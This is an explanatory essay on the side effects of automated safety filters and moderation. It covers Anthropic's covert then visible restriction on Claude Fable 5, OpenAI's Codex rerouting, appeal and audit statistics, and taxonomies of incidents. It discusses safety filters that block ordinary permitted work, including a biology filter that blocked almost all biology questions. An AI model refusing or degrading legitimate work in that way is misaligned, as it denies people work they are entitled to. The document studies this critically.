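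According to jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. As with the biologists, the effect on those concerned could be much larger than the average. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations and they used the model as much as other customers did, the safeguard would weaken 30% of their answers. If they used it ten times as much, the share would be about 3%.

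Anthropic restricted this work because it feared that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the restriction. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it must be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic believed it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives".

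Critics objected within hours. Goldman (2026) collected several of their statements in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

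Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, suggested that the safeguard would hinder people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. That was probably an exaggeration, since Anthropic said the safeguard targeted work such as the infrastructure for training large models. But a medical researcher who got a poor answer could not check whether the safeguard had caused it.

Anthropic apologised the day after the launch, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about biology and cybersecurity already did, and it revised the system card on June 11. Lambert, who had asked why Anthropic did not do this, welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. Making the restriction visible also does not address Howard's objection, because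 Anthropic can still use the unrestricted model for its own research.

### Visible and invisible errors

Suppose a researcher asks a model to write two programs, each training a small language model with a different method, and a filter wrongly flags one of the requests. If the researcher sees a notice, they can have one model write both programs and rerun the comparison, or report the mistake. If the filter secretly weakens one program, the researcher may conclude that its training method is worse and publish that result, with neither the researcher nor the company aware of the error.

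Hidden errors also make correct answers less useful. If a company may weaken answers without notice, anyone working near the restricted subject has to wonder whether a filter caused each disappointing answer, though the great majority were not affected by one. Always announcing a fallback to another model avoids this doubt, because users who see no notice know which model answered.

The new, visible filter probably flagged more harmless requests than the hidden one, if Anthropic was right that a visible filter has to cover a wider range of requests. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. But users can count and contest visible mistakes, and Anthropic had published no independent check of its claim that hidden mistakes would be rare.

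A notice also helps only if users see it. In July, Anthropic was already notifying users of fallbacks, but many still blamed the model, possibly because people leave programming tools running unattended for long periods and then judge the result without reading every message that appeared along the way.

### Rerouting in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI introduced a similar system in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming tool Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal passwords, and ran classifiers to detect suspicious activity.

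When the classifiers flagged activity as high-risk, OpenAI sent it to an older model, GPT-5.2. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI said it expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but warned that it might catch legitimate work. At first, only a test version of Codex's command-line program told users when it happened, and OpenAI promised notices elsewhere within days. Until then, other users could discover the switch only if they suspected it and checked their request logs for the name of the responding model.

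The checks also applied to whole accounts, so a programmer whose account OpenAI had flagged could lose access to the newer model for all work until they verified their identity. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

OpenAI changed the procedure for GPT-5.6, a later model. It says that a suspicious request now triggers an additional automated check, which slows the answer. The user can wait or choose a faster, less capable model, and Codex does not switch models without telling the user. OpenAI also says that a notice doesn't mean the user has broken a rule.

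Account-wide checks still apply to people who send many requests that the software classifies as risky. For a time, every request they send to certain models may go through the extra check, even if it has nothing to do with security or biology. Users can mark a decision as wrong, but this does not lift the checks immediately.

A system that rates users' risk by counting their flags is likely to affect people who ask many security questions for legitimate work. If the software wrongly flags 2% of harmless security questions, an engineer who asks 300 a week will collect about six flags a week, while someone who asks five a week will collect about one every ten weeks. The system will rate the engineer as the greater risk, even though the engineer's questions are no more suspicious than the other person's.

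### Verified access

The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is dangerous. OpenAI gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing a program or someone planning to attack it. Google's reviewers had the same problem with the fathers' medical photographs. Both AI companies therefore offer looser filters to people who show who they are and what they do.

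OpenAI lets individual security workers verify their identity and lets companies request access for a team. A separate, invitation-only programme offers even more permissive models. Anthropic runs one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company recently expanded both.

If verification works, attackers make up a smaller share of the people using the looser filter, so the company can allow more dual-use requests at the same level of risk. Verification also helps professionals whose frequent fallbacks are hidden in the average rate. In the example of the million sessions, approving the 2,000 research biologists would help them more than any plausible improvement in the public classifier.

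Applying for access to a less filtered model takes time and requires users to give up some privacy, and not everyone can qualify. OpenAI does not approve applicants automatically and acknowledges that its programme may not suit everyone. In company-managed workspaces, approval covers only named internal uses and does not extend to the company's customers. A student or an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only some American organisations could use it, and the company was working with the American government to extend access abroad. A foreign laboratory doing the same harmless research had to keep using the filtered model.

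A biologist approved under Anthropic's life sciences programme can still trigger the cybersecurity filter when writing laboratory software, because the programme leaves all safeguards outside biology in place.

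## How side effects come to light and are recorded

When an AI company tells users that a filter has intervened, the users can report mistakes. Someone then has to collect the reports and estimate how common the mistakes are. The company holds most of the data needed for this but seldom publishes enough for anyone else to check, so outsiders have to combine several kinds of evidence, each with its own gaps.

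| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Wrong decisions that the affected person noticed and contested | Hidden restrictions, and wrong decisions that people accepted |
| Random re-review of decisions | Wrong flags and misses, with their frequency | Very rare errors, and errors that nobody can recognise without more context |
| Outside audits with test inputs | Wrong flags and misses on items whose right answer the auditor knows | How often such items occur in ordinary use |
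| Leaks | Problems that the operator measured but did not publish | Problems that the operator never measured |
| Journalism | Failures with a victim who will talk and a story that readers can follow | Dull, technical or shameful cases |
| Courts | Internal documents, and whether the system was lawful | Harms too small to sue over |
| Public inquiries | Who knew about a problem, and when | Anything outside the inquiry's remit |

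Leaks, lawsuits and inquiries provide the best evidence of what an operator knew. Frances Haugen, for example, leaked an internal Meta figure on wrongly deleted Arabic posts that no user's appeal could have produced. But such evidence often arrives late, as when the Royal Commission into Robodebt reported more than three years after the scheme ended. Journalists work faster, but they choose striking cases, so nobody can calculate an error rate from their stories.

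### How many errors appeals miss

Michigan's review of its unemployment fraud findings provides a rare measure of how many errors appeals expose. The state reviewed every case and reversed 44,000 findings. Appeals had exposed about 4,600 of these, roughly one in ten.

Nobody has published such a recount for Content ID, the software that compares YouTube uploads with reference files from copyright owners. When it finds a match, it makes a claim for the owner, who can block the video or take its advertising revenue. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives these figures from YouTube's latest copyright transparency report:

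- Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims.
- Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%.
- Uploaders won 67.42% of the disputes, or about 8.66 million.

The error rate that the disputes establish is therefore:

8.66 million / 2,502.9 million = 0.35%

That is about one claim in 290. Nobody disputed the other 2.49 billion claims, and the report doesn't give the number of those that were wrong. The table shows what different numbers would mean.

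| Share of undisputed claims that were wrong | Wrong claims in total | Overall error rate | Share of wrong claims that disputes exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.7 million | 0.35% | 100% |
| 1% | 33.6 million | 1.3% | 26% |
| 5% | 133 million | 5.3% | 7% |
| 10% | 258 million | 10.3% | 3% |

All four rows are consistent with YouTube's figures. Applying the 67% to the undisputed claims would be a mistake, because people presumably dispute the claims they expect to beat.

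An undisputed claim may also be wrong. Copyright owners chose to take the advertising revenue in over 90% of claims, so the video usually stays online. An uploader who earns nothing from it therefore has little reason to object, and uploaders who do earn money may be afraid to dispute a claim. Pixel Envy's *YouTube’s Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's argument that creators who depend on YouTube avoid anything that could jeopardize their accounts.

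Uploaders are far more likely to contest a copyright claim when their video is removed. They appealed 9.9% of removals that copyright owners requested through YouTube's web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. Some of the gap is probably due to less valid claims, since YouTube's reviewers judged over 6% of the web-form requests likely to be false assertions of ownership.

The 0.35% is an uncertain measure of mistaken claims. According to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, a dispute counts as a win for the uploader if the claimant withdraws the claim or doesn't reply within 30 days, so some of the 8.66 million claims may have been valid ones that the owner didn't defend. The disputes that uploaders lost at first may also include errors, because uploaders who appealed those losses won 75% of the time.

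### Tests with known answers

Auditors can find errors without waiting for complaints by uploading test videos. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode and recorded which ones Content ID claimed. It claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone, which they blame on "copyright trolls", and missed 45% of those it should have claimed. Disputes would have exposed almost none of the misses, because uploaders only dispute claims made against their videos.

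The audit also found that Content ID protected music from the major record labels better than music from independent ones. Bechtold and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use the system, and they consider the matching technology advanced. Dispute figures alone would not have been enough to tell whether the rules or the technology caused the errors.

The audit's 45% is a false positive rate, but the share of claims that are wrong also depends on what people upload. Suppose 1,000 uploads contain music, and 50 of them use music that nobody is entitled to claim. At the audit's rates, Content ID would make about 522 correct claims and 22 wrong ones, so 4% of its claims would be wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 uploads used such music, 17% of its claims would be wrong. Test uploads cannot show how common such music is among real uploads, and the audit's rates depend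 on which music the auditors chose.

### What the Digital Services Act makes public

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish much of this information themselves. It has applied to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, since August 2023 and to the rest since February 2024. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) describes its main disclosure duties. A platform that removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons and submit that statement to the European Commission's public database. Platforms must also publish regular reports that include the error rates of their automated moderation.

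For the second half of 2025, platforms had to use a common template for the first time. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the reports of the eight largest social networks. The table shows the error measures that seven of them reported. The last column is a calculation from those measures. With A for accuracy, P for precision and R for recall, the base rate π in the material a platform tested is:

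π = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R × (1 − P) / P]

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Facebook | 100% (rounded) | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
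| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | over 100%, which is impossible |

TikTok, X and Pinterest seem to have tested their software mainly on material that broke the rules, while YouTube and Facebook used something closer to a normal mix. Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same set of items. If a platform averaged its results over languages or categories, the formula is only approximate, but in that case the platforms' figures wouldn't be comparable either.

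Software that never flagged anything would have had about the same accuracy as YouTube. A recall of 0.15% is so low that YouTube may have calculated it in an unusual way.

The largest platforms also have to break these measures down by official EU language. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead.

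### Gaps in the public database

The eight platforms sent the Commission's database 630 million statements of reasons in the second half of 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that the database and the transparency reports now use the same categories so that anyone can check one against the other. When Trujillo and colleagues did so, they found large mismatches. YouTube reported 29.95 million actions it had taken on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database contained only 170,000. Snapchat reported 19.79 million and submitted 690,000. Facebook's totals were much closer, with 172 million reported and 184 million submitted.

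The two sources also differ on automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its statements as not automated, even though it acted on the posts almost instantly.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found widespread inconsistencies in the 353 million statements from the database's first 100 days, most of all in those from X. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from around the 2024 European elections and found that the early problems had persisted. Reported moderation patterns hardly changed around the vote, but the study could not determine whether the platforms had taken no special measures or the database had failed to show them.

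Even complete and consistent statements would not show whether a decision was right, because they contain only metadata, such as the type of content and the rule it supposedly broke. Researchers cannot link a statement to a particular post, so anyone who wants to read the posts needs the platform's cooperation. Verfassungsblog's *Hack the DSA* (2025) notes that researchers have been able to use the DSA's data access provisions only since October 29, 2025.

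### Reversals by platforms and dispute bodies

The DSA also gives users a right to appeal to the platform. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed since the law took effect. As with Content ID, the number of reversals is only a minimum for the number of mistakes.

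Users who disagree with a platform's decision can also go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, whose decisions are not binding. The Commission reports that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, made 10,285 decisions about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other services from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

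| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after review of the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld after review of the content | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 |

The centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. Including the default decisions would raise the users' success rate to 88%, but the centre had not judged whether the platform was right in those cases.

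The 59% overturn rate combines different kinds of cases. The centre overturned 52% of removals and 35% of account suspensions, but 63% of decisions to leave reported content online. Over 70% of the cases it reviewed concerned content left online, and more than 1,000 came from three organisations that collect hate speech. These organisations presumably chose clear examples, so the 63% doesn't show how often platforms wrongly reject reports in general. Disputes over content left online still reveal rule-breaking content that platforms failed to remove, which appeals against removals can't do.

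Account suspensions remain almost unexamined. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but could review fewer than 150. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Some platforms told the centre that they could not find the post, even though the user had provided the agreed information.

A decision in the user's favour doesn't always lead to a correction. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' cases and knows of only a handful that they carried out.

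### Two records of the Discord bans

Incident databases collect individual failures so that others can learn from them. Two of them list Discord's mistaken bans over harmless images. One of these, the AI Incident Database, has a submission queue and human editors. Its entry on the bans names the editor responsible and links to an article in *The Verge* and Discord's own explanation on X. An incident normally needs a report from outside the database to be listed. A "variant", which has the same causes, harms and AI system as a listed incident, does not need one, and the editors add it to the existing entry.

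The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects cases from news sources it considers reputable. AI wrote both the summary and the reasons for inclusion in the entry *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users*. The case was classified as an "incident" because an AI system's malfunction had directly led to actual harm. If the harm had been only potential, it would have been a "hazard".

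| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| How the case enters | Submissions and human editors | Automatic search of the news |
| Cause given | A bug turned upload restrictions into bans and stopped cleared accounts from being restored | The software confused harmless images with illegal ones, and the bans bypassed human review |
| Date given | July 7, 2026, when Discord acknowledged the bans | May to July 2026 |
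| Harm | Wrongful bans | Psychological harm to consumers |

The OECD's entry leaves out that Discord's staff had reviewed the pictures and cleared the accounts. Someone who read only that entry might recommend adding a human check that Discord already had. The human editors' summary is more useful here, although automatic collection can cover far more news than a few editors can.

### How news coverage skews the counts

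Each database records the Discord bans as a single incident, although they affected about 8,400 accounts. A count of incidents therefore doesn't measure how many people a type of system has harmed. The count also depends heavily on what journalists notice. The AI Incident Database created its entry for the bans in mid-July, about two months after they began.

Suppose monitoring systems fail 100 times in each of two countries. In the first, reporters cover 20 of the failures in English, and all 20 enter a database of such incidents. In the second, reporters cover ten in a language that the database's editors and software handle less well, and only two enter it. The first country appears to have ten times as many failures. A government could also make its record look better by restricting the press.

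In the hate speech disputes, the Slovak organisation digiQ reported posts in Slovak that platforms had left online, and Appeals Centre Europe overturned 84% of the decisions it reviewed. The pattern emerged because digiQ filed many individual disputes. A news search could easily miss such failures, because no single post would have made much of a news story.

Whether a side effect comes to light also depends on whom it harms. A company that loses its account can issue a press release, but a parent whom Google has reported for child abuse has good reason to stay silent. People whom a detector failed to protect may never learn that it was running.

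Comparing the two databases would not fully correct for this. Statisticians sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate the total number of cases, including those on neither list. If one list has 100 cases, the other has 200 and 80 appear on both, the estimate is 100 × 200 / 80 = 250. But the method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. When both lists depend on the same news stories, they overlap too much, so the estimate is too low.

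### Measuring errors with a random sample

A sound measurement starts with separate random samples of what the software flagged and what it let through. Suppose a platform checks a million posts a day and flags 10,000 of them. A simple random sample of 11,000 posts would contain only about 110 flagged ones, so the platform instead samples 1,000 flagged posts and 10,000 unflagged ones, then scales each result up to the size of its full group.

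| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Posts in the sample | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors that reviewers find | 150 wrong flags | 20 misses |
| Estimated errors among all posts | 1,500 | 1,980 |

The software's precision is 85%. It correctly flagged about 8,500 posts and missed about 1,980, so its recall is 8,500 / 10,480, or 81%. The recall is much less certain than the precision because the estimate of missed posts is based on only 20 misses found in the sample. From sampling error alone, the true recall could be anywhere between about 74% and 88%. The platform can narrow that range by sampling more of the posts that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and giving each of those posts less weight in the total.

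Reviewers should not know what the software decided, because they might follow its decision, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment often did. Mixing flagged and unflagged posts in one queue hides this from them. At least two people who know the language and the subject should judge each post independently, and the platform should publish how often they disagreed. If experts disagree on 10% of posts, a measured error rate of 8% may be due more to an unclear rule than to a bad detector.

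Even careful reviewers miss some errors when they lack context, as with the San Francisco father's medical photographs. Reviewers could record one judgment before reading the user's explanation and another after. Comparing the two would show how many errors come from missing context.

### Cost and privacy

If two people spend two minutes each on every post, the sample of 11,000 takes about 730 hours to review. Getting separate results of the same quality for all 24 official EU languages would take about 17,600 hours, and halving the margin of error would require four times as many posts. A large platform could do that much reviewing a few times a year, but a small one probably could not. If only one unflagged item in a million is a violation, finding 20 missed violations would mean reviewing about 20 million items.

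Most unflagged items belong to people who aren't suspected of anything. Rereading a sample of public posts intrudes on them very little, but rereading private messages would expose innocent conversations to strangers. On an end-to-end encrypted service, the operator can't read messages unless users hand them over, and users who volunteer may differ from those who refuse.

Breaking results down by group is also difficult because a platform may not know its users' ethnicity or religion, and collecting that information puts users at risk if it leaks. Researchers can instead infer a person's group from the text, as Sap's team did with dialect, but they will misclassify some people. Auditors can use test inputs to avoid reading anyone's messages, but they still have to learn from the operator how common such items are in real traffic.

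## How researchers classify side effects

Editors of incident databases have to file each case under a category, and their choice affects which searches will find it. If an editor files a wrongful ban under "software bug", a search for harm caused by safety measures will miss it. The oldest sets of categories come from sociology and from the study of industrial control rooms, and the newest from collections of news reports about AI.

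### Unexpected results and the people who watch machines

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why actions have results that nobody expected. Merton gave five reasons:

- Ignorance: people don't know enough to predict the result.
- Error: people misjudge the situation, often by assuming that what worked before will work again.
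- Immediate interest: people want the intended result so much that they disregard the others.
- Basic values: people feel bound to act and don't weigh the consequences.
- Self-defeating prediction: a forecast changes people's behaviour, so it fails to come true.

Britain's suspension of child benefit is an example of error in Merton's list, because the tax authority relied on a pilot that had tested a different procedure. The list covers only results that people failed to anticipate, so it excludes mistakes that an operator predicts and accepts, such as the flagged flowers in North Rhine-Westphalia.

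In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how automating an industrial plant can make its operators' problems worse. Designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but the designers' own mistakes become a major source of trouble. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. They must take over when something goes wrong, which is when they need the most skill, but they have lost skill through lack of practice. Until then they watch for rare faults, and even motivated people can't do that effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the faults instead, but someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators also have what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task", which is to check a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

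Meta's language models raise that last problem. The company reports that the models make fewer errors than human reviewers, yet humans are still supposed to play a key role in some appeals. A reviewer who sees only the post and policy the model saw has little reason to overrule it, but reading the user's explanation gives the reviewer information the model lacked.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) uses "irony" in Bainbridge's sense, for a solution that increases the problem it was meant to reduce. An AI-writing detector would be an example if it drove honest students to AI editing tools. Most wrong flags aren't ironies, since mistaking a picture of a flower for an abuse image doesn't produce more abuse images.

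Parasuraman and Riley (1997) classified how people interact with automation as use, misuse, disuse, or abuse. Use means choosing to turn automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, and disuse means neglecting it. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without considering how this affects the people who work with it. AI companies use "misuse" differently, for requests that could help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

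At Michigan, most alerts from the first Epic sepsis model were false, which gave staff good reason for disuse. Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse mainly to false alarms, which often occur because nobody considered the base rate when setting the threshold. They also say that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An investigator who finds that nurses ignored an alarm should therefore also ask who chose the threshold.

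### Direct and hidden feedback loops

Engineers often classify side effects by what happens to a system's data. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper on maintaining such systems over the long term, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google distinguish two kinds of feedback loop. In a direct loop, a model influences which data it will later learn from. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through their effects on the world. In their example, a bug in one investment company's stock-market model changes the prices and trades that a rival company's model responds to.

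A platform creates a direct feedback loop when it trains its next classifier on the posts its current one removed. A hidden feedback loop occurred in a simulated hospital that used one model to predict deaths and another to predict kidney injury, because doctors' responses to each model made the other less accurate.

To limit direct loops, Sculley and colleagues suggest making some decisions at random or shielding part of the data from the model's influence. The Saudi sepsis trial did something similar for a different purpose. Staff in some wards could not yet see the alerts, so the alerts did not affect those wards' records. Hidden loops are harder to address because they can connect systems that have nothing else in common, and engineers who examine only their own system may never find one. Both kinds are harder to notice when they develop slowly, for example because a company seldom updates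 its model.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, divide loops more finely, according to which step of automated decision-making each type changes. In their account, a person enters the system, the system records some of their characteristics, and a model makes a prediction that leads to a decision. The observed outcome may then become training data.

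| Loop | What the decision changes | Example from Pagan and colleagues | Example from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system | Non-native speakers give up a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Pupils stop writing to teachers about a crisis because software reads their email |
| Individual | What the person is really like or does | Recommended news changes a reader's opinions | An honest student starts using AI to avoid a false accusation |
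| Feature | What the system records about the person | A repaid loan raises a credit score | Repeated flags put a Codex user's whole account under extra checks |
| Model | The data used to train or test the model | Police record crime only where they patrol | A platform trains a classifier on its own removals |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default | Early treatment after an alarm prevents sepsis |

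Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when the affected person acts strategically, as the student in the table does. They say there is no model loop if new records enter the training data regardless of what the system decided. For example, residents report burglaries to the police whether or not there was a patrol.

The team checked its scheme against 24 papers on automated decisions and could classify every example. Only one of those papers discussed an outcome loop, the kind that can make a useful sepsis alarm look useless. An outcome loop can make a prediction look either right or wrong. The higher interest rate helps the lender's prediction come true, while the early treatment makes the hospital's prediction look false. An operator therefore can't tell from the type of loop whether the recorded error rate is too high or too low.

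The two schemes don't correspond exactly. A sepsis alarm changes the outcomes in its own future training data without selecting which patients that data includes, so it matches neither definition in Sculley and colleagues. The chain in Pagan and colleagues represents one system, so representing the hospital with two models would require two chains and a link between them.

### Systems that don't work

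Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that debates about the ethics of AI often skip the question of whether a product works at all. Their opening example is MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud. They selected 283 cases from a repository of AI incidents and controversies known as AIAAIC, tagged each with the cause of the failure, and revised the tags in meetings until they had ten types in four groups:

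- Impossible tasks: conceptually impossible ones, such as inferring criminality from a face, and practically impossible ones.
- Engineering failures: faults of design, faults of implementation, and missing safety features.
- Failures after deployment: lack of robustness, failure under attack, and unanticipated interactions.
- Communication failures: falsified or overstated capabilities, and misrepresented ones.

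In their view, a product that works should be judged by weighing its harms against its benefits, while one that does not work should not be on the market at all. This is a strong argument against inferring criminality from faces, but it applies less well to most monitoring systems, which work to some degree and, like the detector of price jumps, work better in some conditions than in others.

Raji and colleagues also concentrated on faults in the product itself, not failures in its surroundings that caused harm through it. This makes the cases easier to compare, but it excludes much of what went wrong with the systems from earlier sections. For example, it leaves out the Dutch rule on repaying childcare allowance and the way Baltimore County's schools sent out gun alerts and cancellations.

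### Catalogues of risks and incidents

Other researchers have built broader catalogues of harm from AI. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched academic databases and consulted experts to find existing classifications, then extracted every risk they listed. By March 2025 the repository, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), held 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The team adapted two earlier schemes and changed them until the risks fitted. One of the resulting schemes records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The other has 24 subdomains in seven domains:

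- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) bases its categories on actual incidents instead of published lists. Two researchers coded 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024, all taken from the AIAAIC repository. They identified 13 types of incident across four stages: training, deployment, application, and communication with users. For each incident they also recorded the cause, who was responsible, who disclosed it, and what followed. Organisations' policies and decisions contributed to 58% of the incidents, and technical faults to 12%.

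The researchers left out many relevant cases. They started with 622 reports and selected 210 that the repository had labelled as privacy or ethics issues. When they checked 20 reports without those labels, 12 also met their definitions. If that share held for all the other reports, they left out about 250 relevant ones, more than they analysed. They judged that the 12 showed no new patterns, but a sample of 20 could easily miss a rare type of incident.

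Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents from two databases. They identified 41 harms in 12 categories, ranging from political and economic harm to physical injury. They also identified 14 ways in which things went wrong, in four groups:

| Stage at which the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
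| Design | 112 | Problems with collecting and using data (86) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | False statements presented as fact (56) |
| Release | 9 | Uses the developer did not foresee (6) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |

An incident could count in more than one row. When a report left it unclear whether anyone had been harmed, the coders assumed that someone had. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded a user to have their dog put down, and the coders treated the decision as though it had been wrong. The counts may therefore include harms that never happened.

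The skew in news coverage also affects the categories. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of people, dominate both incident collections, so the researchers had plenty of examples for defining deepfake categories. Li and colleagues acknowledge that databases of single, often sudden events tend to miss harm that builds up over months or years. Harm from a feedback loop in police records builds up this way.

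### Agreement between coders

Counts of side effects in each category mean little if two people using the same scheme classify the same cases differently. The repository team reports that two screeners deciding which documents to include agreed on 21 of 23 (91%) in a trial and on every document in a later check of a tenth of the full texts. These figures don't measure agreement on how to classify the risks in those documents.

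In the two incident studies, the coders worked independently and then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. Discussion probably improves the final dataset, but neither study's description of its methods includes the initial rate of agreement. Readers therefore can't tell whether another pair of coders would have produced similar counts.

A raw percentage would also need correcting for chance. About 60% of Li's incidents involved a failure of use. Two coders who assigned that label at random to 60% of cases would agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

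kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agreed on 80% of cases, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.58, or a little over half of the possible improvement over chance.

### What "side effect" means in AI safety

Researchers in AI safety also use "side effect" in a narrower sense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses the "negative side effects" of an agent, a system that acts on its own to achieve a goal. In its example, a robot knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room because its designers rewarded it for moving the box and didn't account for the vase.

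The robot completes its task but causes damage outside it. Most side effects of monitoring, by contrast, are mistakes in the task itself. Discord's software was supposed to find images of child abuse but matched chessboards instead, which Amodei's team would call poor performance. Gaggle's software in Kansas is a closer parallel to the robot, because it did its job when it intercepted an email about suicide but also kept the message from the teacher.

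The remedies differ too. Amodei's team suggested penalising an agent for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Such a penalty could reduce the number of accounts a filter closes needlessly. But a filter is meant to block things, so a general penalty for intervening would also make it miss more of what it should catch.

### Three cases under three schemes

The table applies three of the schemes to Discord's bans over harmless images, Robodebt's averaging of annual income, and the filter that blocked almost all biology questions to Claude Fable 5 at launch.

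| Scheme | Discord's bans | Robodebt | Fable 5's biology filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues: type of failure | Implementation failure | Design failure or impossible task | None, or design failure |
| AI Risk Repository: cause | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Human, intent disputed, after deployment | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| AI Risk Repository: subdomain | Lack of capability or robustness | Lack of capability or robustness | No close match |
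| *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*: type | False, unexpected or disappointing behaviour | Use of unlawful or problematic tools | False, unexpected or disappointing behaviour |
| *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*: cause | Malfunction, lack of fail-safe measures | Legal non-compliance | No close match |

Other coders could defend classifying Robodebt differently, depending on where they think the fault lay. It was a design failure if the mistake was choosing to average, but an impossible task if the mistake was trying to work out fortnightly earnings from an annual total, since no software could do that for people with irregular work. Some coders would leave Robodebt out altogether because it followed a fixed rule. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, for example, adopts the European Commission's definition of AI, under which a system infers how to produce its output.

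The classifications differ most for the Fable 5 filter. Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Anthropic expected the filter to block harmless questions, so its errors count as intentional, as does a fraudster's scam. Searching the repository for side effects only among unintentional risks would therefore miss every error that an operator foresaw and accepted. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* puts the filter in the same type as Discord's bug, because that type includes systems that disappoint users while operating as designed. Under the scheme of Raji and colleagues, the classification depends on whose standard the coder applies, because the filter did what Anthropic wanted but made the model nearly useless to biologists.

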